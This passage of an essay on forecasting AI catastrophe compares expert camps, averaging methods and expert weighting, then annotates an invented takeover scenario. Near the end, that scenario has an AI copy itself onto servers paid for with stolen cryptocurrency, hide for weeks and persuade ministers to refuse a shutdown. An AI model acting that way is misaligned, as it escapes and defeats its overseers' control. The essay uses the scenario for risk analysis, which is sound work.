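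It is harder to show that money causes the disagreement. LEAP's industry professionals did not expect systematically faster progress than its other experts, but that doesn't show whether money influences the leaders themselves. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, yet he wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. That recommendation is against the companies' commercial interest. People who have devoted their careers to AI safety also have a stake, though of a different kind, because their work matters far more if the danger is real. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post thought this made the concerned group more prone to bias than the superforecasters, who would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%.

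The best-supported explanation for the disagreement about catastrophe is that people reason from different starting points. The institute found that sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals after humans reached most continents. The dispute is therefore partly about which history is relevant. Concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. The economists in the Chicago survey reasoned much as the sceptics did, citing the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. Karger and colleagues suspect that some of the economists relied too much on past data, which the survey displayed prominently.

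The forecasting record doesn't show that either habit is better in general. Forecasters who expected slow change were badly wrong about AI's test scores and more accurate about green hydrogen. Sarma and colleagues suggest that researchers in AI forecasting may not yet share standards for what counts as evidence. If so, more data alone might not settle their disputes.

The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. One reader of the institute's post suggested that the concerned group has to rely on long arguments because nobody has built AGI and no cheap, easily copied technology has ever killed more than a million people. Sceptics can simply point to that record. Another reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. This reader argued that failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record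 is strong evidence against such an argument.

This reply has some force, but the superforecasters earned their record on questions that mostly had useful precedents. The concerned group can also argue that if survival depends on many things going right, the optimists are the ones who must defend a long chain of claims. Deciding which side bears the burden of proof does not settle the probability. Many sceptics told the institute that they found even their own low estimates worryingly high.

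## How should a scenario's author weigh conflicting judgments?

An author who consults both camps will get estimates that are far apart. After eight weeks of discussion in the adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 0.12%. An official deciding whether to pay for a precaution may want a single figure, but that figure depends heavily on how the author combines the two estimates.

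### Two ways to average

The arithmetic mean adds the two probabilities and divides by two, which gives 10.1%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. To pool two forecasts this way, the author multiplies their odds, takes the square root and turns the result back into a probability:

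> Concerned group: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
>
> Sceptics: 0.0012 / 0.9988 ≈ 0.0012
>
> Pooled odds: √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173
>
> Pooled probability: 0.0173 / 1.0173 ≈ 1.7%

The choice of averaging method matters much less for middling probabilities. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes a meteorologist whose three weather models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance that a hurricane will hit Miami. The arithmetic mean is 35% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 31%, so a governor would probably make the same decision either way. When the estimates are 20% and 0.12%, the arithmetic mean is about six times the probability given by the geometric mean of the odds.

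Whether that difference changes a decision depends on the plan. A precaution that costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage is worth adopting if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. If it costs $5 billion, the chance has to be above 5%. The table shows which plans are worth adopting under each estimate.

| Worth adopting if the risk is above | Sceptics (0.12%) | Geometric mean of odds (1.7%) | Arithmetic mean (10.1%) | Concerned group (20%) |
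|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 15% | No | No | No | Yes |

The plan with a 1% threshold passes under both averages, so an author proposing it doesn't have to choose between them. The plan with a 5% threshold passes only under the arithmetic mean, so its supporters need to defend using that mean.

### The case for each average

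*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends the arithmetic mean. The mean makes sense when one expert is right and nobody can tell which. If the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, the overall risk is 10.1%. The adversarial collaboration fits this case fairly well, because the two groups had already shared their evidence and still reasoned from different starting points.

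Arithmetic means also add up to 100% when exactly one of the possible outcomes must happen. Suppose a scenario has three possible endings, and each of three experts gives a different ending 50% and the other two 25%. The arithmetic mean for each ending is one-third. The geometric mean of the odds gives each one 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. The author could scale the numbers up, but then the probability of the first ending would rise just because someone had also asked about the other two.

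One argument for the geometric mean of the odds is that it responds to differences between very small probabilities. If the sceptics had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.5%, while the arithmetic mean would still round to 10%. An author who thinks the sceptics have good reasons for choosing one of these numbers over the other will want the average to reflect that choice.

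Neyman and Roughgarden connect the choice between the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds to how people score forecasts. The arithmetic mean matches the Brier score. A close relative of the geometric mean of the odds (identical to it for yes-or-no questions) matches the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event occurs, someone who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980 and someone who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998, almost the same. Their logarithmic scores, −4.6 and −6.9, are far apart. So an author who considers 1% and 0.1% very different forecasts has a reason to use the geometric mean of the odds.

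The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same result whether the author pools the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both camps agree that a discovery triples the odds of catastrophe, which moves the concerned group to 43% and the sceptics to 0.36%. The geometric mean then gives 4.9% either way. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 25.1% and pooling afterwards gives 21.6%. This defect is mild, because the discovery was less surprising to the concerned group, so the author should now trust that group slightly more, which raises the 21.6% to 25.1%.

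The geometric mean has done well on questions that have resolved. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), forecasters use arithmetic averages far more often, although logarithmic pooling, a form of geometric averaging, often performs better. Readers who commented on the essay reported the same for Metaculus questions.

One of those readers gave a lottery example. Nine people estimate the chance of winning as one in 100 million, and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem worth buying. The geometric mean of the odds gives about one in 20 million. Another reader replied with a case in which ten people give the same estimates, but the tenth person is right. They are forecasting whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine make a rough calculation from the length of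 the sequence, while the tenth looks up the sequence and finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. Because the forecasts are identical in both cases, the author could not use a formula to tell which case applies.

Sometimes neither average is right. Suppose two experts each started at 50%, found independent evidence against a claim, and now say 25%. Their combined evidence justifies an estimate of 10%. If they had instead started at 10% and each found independent evidence that raised their estimate to 25%, the combined evidence would justify 50%. Either average would give 25% in both cases. An author therefore needs to know each expert's starting estimate and whether the experts are relying on the same evidence.

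The arithmetic mean seems better here for deciding on a precaution, because expected damage is proportional to the probability and the two camps look like rival views of the world. The geometric mean is more attractive when several forecasters have each considered the same well-defined question and the author will score the combined forecast.

### Why an author might not average at all

Neither group in the adversarial collaboration believed 10.1% or 1.7%. Both figures also depend on the organisers' choice to invite 11 people from each camp, and a different mix would change them even if nothing about AI changed. Suppose they had invited eight sceptics and two concerned people, and everyone gave their own camp's median. The arithmetic mean would be 4.1%, and the geometric mean of the odds would give 0.35%. With eight concerned people and two sceptics, the figures would be 16% and 7.9%.

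An author can avoid this by publishing both numbers and calculating how much trust each plan requires. If a reader thinks there is a chance *w* that the concerned group is right and otherwise accepts the sceptics' figure, the reader's overall risk is:

> *w* × 20% + (1 − *w*) × 0.12%

This exceeds 1% when *w* is above about 4%, and 5% when *w* is above about 25%. Someone who gives the concerned group a one-in-ten chance of being right should therefore adopt the first plan and reject the second.

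Pooling can also hide agreement. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models may give very different figures for annual damage and still rank three safety measures in the same order. A policymaker choosing one of the measures needs only the ranking. Comparing models that disagree shows which assumptions matter most to the result, and a published average would hide that information.

An unpooled report leaves the hardest judgment to the reader, who usually knows less than the author. The author can help by stating their own value of *w* and the reason for it, as long as the report still shows the two original figures.

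Dates need particular care because averaging them can hide experts' disagreement. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that AI will automate a company's research between 2027 and 2031, and another is 90% sure it will happen between 2045 and 2065. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2036 to 2048, mostly years in which neither expects it. Averaging the probability they give to each year keeps both possibilities. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaging the ends of ranges tends to produce overconfident results. In 18 of 33 expert studies, the resulting ranges missed the true value too often for chance to be a likely explanation.

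### Weighting experts by a test

So far every expert in a camp has had equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed for engineering and scientific risks, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. *Expert Elicitation* explains that checking experts is difficult because people turn to them when other data don't exist. The classical model therefore adds calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts don't.

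*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the procedure. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the 95th percentile.

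The organiser counts where the answers actually fell and calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least this badly by luck. That probability is the calibration score:

> Calibration = P(χ² > 2*M* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*))

Here *M* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of answers in each interval, *p* is the share that should fall there, and χ² is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With only ten questions, this formula is a rough approximation.

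Calibration isn't enough, because an expert who gave enormous ranges could be well calibrated and useless. The model also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a small part of the range that all the experts' answers cover. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by informativeness, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. In this example there are ten questions, the informativeness scores are invented, and the cutoff is 0.05:

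| | Answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 41% |
| Expert B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 59% |
| Expert C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.006 | 0% |

C gave the narrowest ranges and might well have sounded the most authoritative in a meeting, but six of the ten answers fell outside those ranges. B gets more weight than A because B was more precise.

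However, the difference between calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.39 means little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with these scores who gave the same 90% ranges. The second expert differed only in four middle estimates, which happened to be exactly right, and scored lower because of how the formula counts exact hits. Hanea and Nane recommend using the score to separate good calibration from bad, not to rank people who are all reasonably good. Many experts fail even that test, with 73% of the 322 experts in studies before 2006 scoring below 0.05.

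Colson and Cooke tested whether performance weights help on questions that weren't used to set them. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, they used 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand. The advantage came from precision, as the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but only about three-quarters as well calibrated.

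That is good evidence, but it comes from a co-author with an obvious stake in the method, and other researchers had reached conflicting conclusions. The benefit was larger in panels with at least one well-calibrated expert. In a study called San Diego, equal weights did better no matter how many questions the researchers used to set the unequal weights.

### Can the weights carry over to a takeover?

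Colson and Cooke could test the weights only on other calibration questions, because researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about. The classical model assumes that experts who do well on calibration questions will also do well on the real ones. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another, so they want calibration questions that match the subject and format of the real ones. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how those quantities were related.

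An author could meet that standard for some claims in an AI scenario. A panel forecasting time horizons for 2028 could first forecast those of models due next month. A panel on biological uplift could predict the results of a laboratory trial before the researchers announce them. These questions concern the same subject as the claims, have numerical answers and resolve soon.

There are no calibration questions for a takeover. A takeover is also a yes-or-no event, whereas nearly all applications of the classical model concern continuous quantities. Hanea and Nane warn that the version of the model for probabilities needs many more calibration questions. Sarma and colleagues think weighting forecasters by their records can substantially improve accuracy on near-term questions, but they consider extending it to distant ones an unsolved problem. The 2022 tournament offers little support for doing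 so, since forecasters' accuracy there had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk.

Weighting forecasters by the wrong test could distort the estimate of catastrophe. Suppose an author sees that AI experts forecast benchmark scores better than superforecasters and gives the concerned group three times the sceptics' weight. The arithmetic mean of the two groups' estimates of catastrophe rises from 10.1% to 15%. That increase comes from a test of who understands the pace of progress, although both groups in the adversarial collaboration already expected AI to outperform people at most economically relevant work by 2100. It would be safer to apply the weights only to the scenario's dates and scores, and not to the estimate of catastrophe.

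### Five steps and two routes

Even when experts agree about every step, a scenario's author can misjudge how likely the whole scenario is. Suppose a takeover scenario has five steps, and experts give each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%, so the scenario is about twice as likely to fail as to happen.

The outcome that the story illustrates can still be more likely than not. If a second, independent route to a takeover also has five steps at 80%, the chance that at least one route succeeds is:

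> 1 − (1 − 0.33)² ≈ 55%

Real routes are rarely independent. If the two routes share their first two steps, such as a company building a very capable AI system and the system having goals nobody intended, the chance of a takeover falls to 49%. If they share every step, they are the same route and the chance is 33%.

An objection to one step lowers the chance of a takeover more when several routes depend on that step. Suppose an expert shows that one step in the first route has only a 20% chance. If the routes are independent, that route's chance falls from 33% to 8%, but the chance of a takeover by either route falls only from 55% to 38%. If both routes share the step, the chance of a takeover falls from 49% to 12%. An author with limited access to experts should therefore ask first about the steps that several routes share.

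Adding details that the outcome doesn't depend on makes the story less likely but doesn't change the probability of the outcome. If the author also specifies the company, the month and the country, and each guess has a 50% chance of being right, the chance of that exact story falls from 33% to 4%. A critic who says the scenario is very unlikely to come true as written is correct, but that is almost no evidence about the risk of a takeover.

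An author who adds up the probabilities of a few written scenarios can underestimate the total risk. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe pointed out that a chosen set of scenarios covers only some of the possible routes to harm, which makes many such estimates lower bounds. A lower bound is enough to show that a precaution is worthwhile, but it can't show that an AI system is safe, because the missing routes might account for most of the danger.

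### Planning without agreed probabilities

Sarma and colleagues, who use defence planning as their model, advise governments to treat forecasts as tools for structuring scenarios, not as estimates for optimising a policy.

The advice is most convincing for measures that help in almost any future, such as hiring officials who can evaluate AI systems. The government will need these officials urgently if very capable AI arrives in 2030, and they will still be useful in the meantime if it doesn't arrive until 2050.

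Sarma and colleagues also match each kind of policy to the evidence that should trigger it. Security measures should begin as soon as a system demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if the system isn't yet on sale. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, although governments have to build the retraining and benefit schemes years earlier. With this approach, planners have to notice events promptly rather than predict their dates.

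Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, gives another reason to plan this way. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but there is no record of how often civilisations survive the arrival of very capable AI. Like GO-Science, the group recommends testing strategies against several futures, but part of its aim is to find out which questions are worth forecasting.

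The main objection is that far too many futures are plausible. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues of 14 uncertainties about AI, with 47 possible values in total and more than 15 million combinations. If only one combination in a thousand were plausible, about 15,000 would remain. Kilian and colleagues used experts' forecasts to reduce the combinations to four scenarios, so the selection still relied on judgments of likelihood.

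Jackson and colleagues add that scenarios without numbers can't support a defensible risk threshold or settle trade-offs between policies. Suppose a health ministry can afford to prepare for only one of two epidemics that would do equal damage. If one has a 1% chance and the other a 0.01% chance, preparing for the first does 100 times as much good, but "plausible" describes both. Convergence Analysis concedes that a strategy will more likely work in some scenarios than in all of them, and that planners then have to decide which scenarios are more likely.

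The usual reply is that one mistake is worse than the other, because an unnecessary evaluation team wastes some money, while a missing one could contribute to a disaster. Sarma and colleagues accept this argument for evaluation but warn that it could justify almost any precaution. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from competitors or block useful defences, and nobody can count the inventions they prevent.

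An author doesn't need an agreed probability to recommend cheap measures that help in most futures. For an expensive measure, the author can work out the probability above which it is worthwhile and compare that threshold with each camp's estimate. Estimates that differ by a factor of 150 may still fall on the same side of the threshold. If they don't, the author knows that the disagreement affects the recommendation.

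### Marking up a scenario

A reader of a finished scenario usually can't see any of this. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a scenario doesn't show which details are essential to the plot, and that it would be awkward to write a story in which the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". In *AI 2027*, it put some of that information in footnotes and expandable boxes. An author could do this systematically. Here is an invented passage:

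> In March 2029 an AI system takes over all the research at Larkfield, an AI company in Seattle. By June, Larkfield is improving its AI four times as fast as before. In August the system copies itself onto servers in Singapore that it rents with stolen cryptocurrency, and runs there unnoticed for six weeks. When Larkfield's engineers find the copies, they ask Singapore's government to shut the servers down, but the system has already persuaded two ministers to refuse.

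**The author should mark the claims that the plot depends on.** The author can test each detail by changing it. The ending still works if Seattle becomes Toronto, or if the system earns its money from freelance programming instead of stealing it. But if the copies run unnoticed for six hours instead of six weeks, the system has no time to win over any ministers. The author included the speed-up by June, which looks optional, because the system of March 2029 wasn't good enough at hiding or persuasion. The author should give this reason in the annotation, since an expert who thinks the March system was already good enough could accept the ending without the speed-up.

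**An author should record the judgments by group, with the evidence.** In the table, each claim assumes that the earlier ones are true. The forecasts are invented and show each group's median, with the range of its middle half in brackets. The last column describes real evidence from 2026.

| Claim | AI researchers | Superforecasters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does all of a company's research by March 2029 | 50% (30–70%) | 25% (10–40%) | Company records: Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August |
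| 2. Progress becomes four times as fast within three months | 40% (20–65%) | 10% (4–20%) | An outside estimate, based partly on judgment, that Anthropic's progress was about twice the historical rate |
| 3. Copies run unnoticed for six weeks | 40% (20–60%) | 30% (15–50%) | Real incidents: AI systems broke out of test environments in July, but did not show that they could stay hidden for weeks |
| 4. The system persuades ministers to refuse a shutdown | 30% (5–60%) | 30% (5–55%) | Arguments and analogies with human lobbying; no direct test |

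The last column keeps readers from treating all the percentages alike. Both groups give the fourth claim 30%, but their agreement is weak support because nobody has tested the claim and the ranges are very wide. The author should also ask for a direct estimate of the whole scenario, as with Carlsmith's premises.

**Write a branch where a crux divides the experts.** If one person held all the researchers' medians, that person would give the story a 2.4% chance. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%. The groups differ most on the second claim, by a factor of four. If the superforecasters accepted the researchers' figure for that claim alone, their total would rise to 0.9%, so this is the best place for a branch:

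> By June, Larkfield is improving its AI only 1.5 times as fast as before, because its experiments have to wait for chips. In August the system copies itself, but it is no better at hiding than it was in March, and the server company finds the copies within a day. Larkfield switches the system off for a month, while its two main rivals keep theirs running.

The branch needs as much detail as the main story, or readers relying on the simulation heuristic will underestimate its likelihood. The author should also mark the branch's new claims, such as the server company's ability to find the copies so quickly. In this example, the median researcher gives the fourfold speed-up only a 40% chance even after AI has taken over the research, so the author should present the main story as a warning rather than as the expected course of events.

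**A scenario's author should name the observation that would force a revision.** Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering assumptions about slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. An author who uses that trigger needs to define it, because an AI system can write most of a company's code without leading most of its research. Sarma and colleagues also caution against automatic tripwires, since AI has passed many remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy. An author can apply a trigger more strictly than a government can, because changing a paragraph is easy.

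For the second claim, the author might write, "If an outside assessor finds before 2029 that AI leads at least 80% of a major company's research, but progress has stayed below twice its earlier rate for six months, the branch becomes the main story." If progress instead reaches four times its earlier rate while people still lead half the research, the first claim is no longer necessary and the danger could begin sooner.

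A security test could force a revision of the third claim. Researchers could release 20 harmless copies of an AI system on a cloud company's network, with its permission but without telling the staff who look for intruders. If each copy had a 40% chance of staying hidden for six weeks, as the median researcher supposes, the staff would have about a one in 27,000 chance of finding all 20, assuming that finding one didn't help them find the others. If they found all 20, the author would have to explain why the system of August 2029 would be so much better at hiding, and repeat the test on each new generation of models.

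The fourth claim is harder to test, but researchers could have AI systems and professional lobbyists try to change the minds of former ministers in a mock cabinet. If the AI did no better than the lobbyists, the author would need another reason for the refusal. Perhaps the same servers run Singapore's hospitals and port, and the ministers are more afraid of switching them off than of leaving them on. People who have managed a national emergency could judge how likely that is much better than AI experts could.
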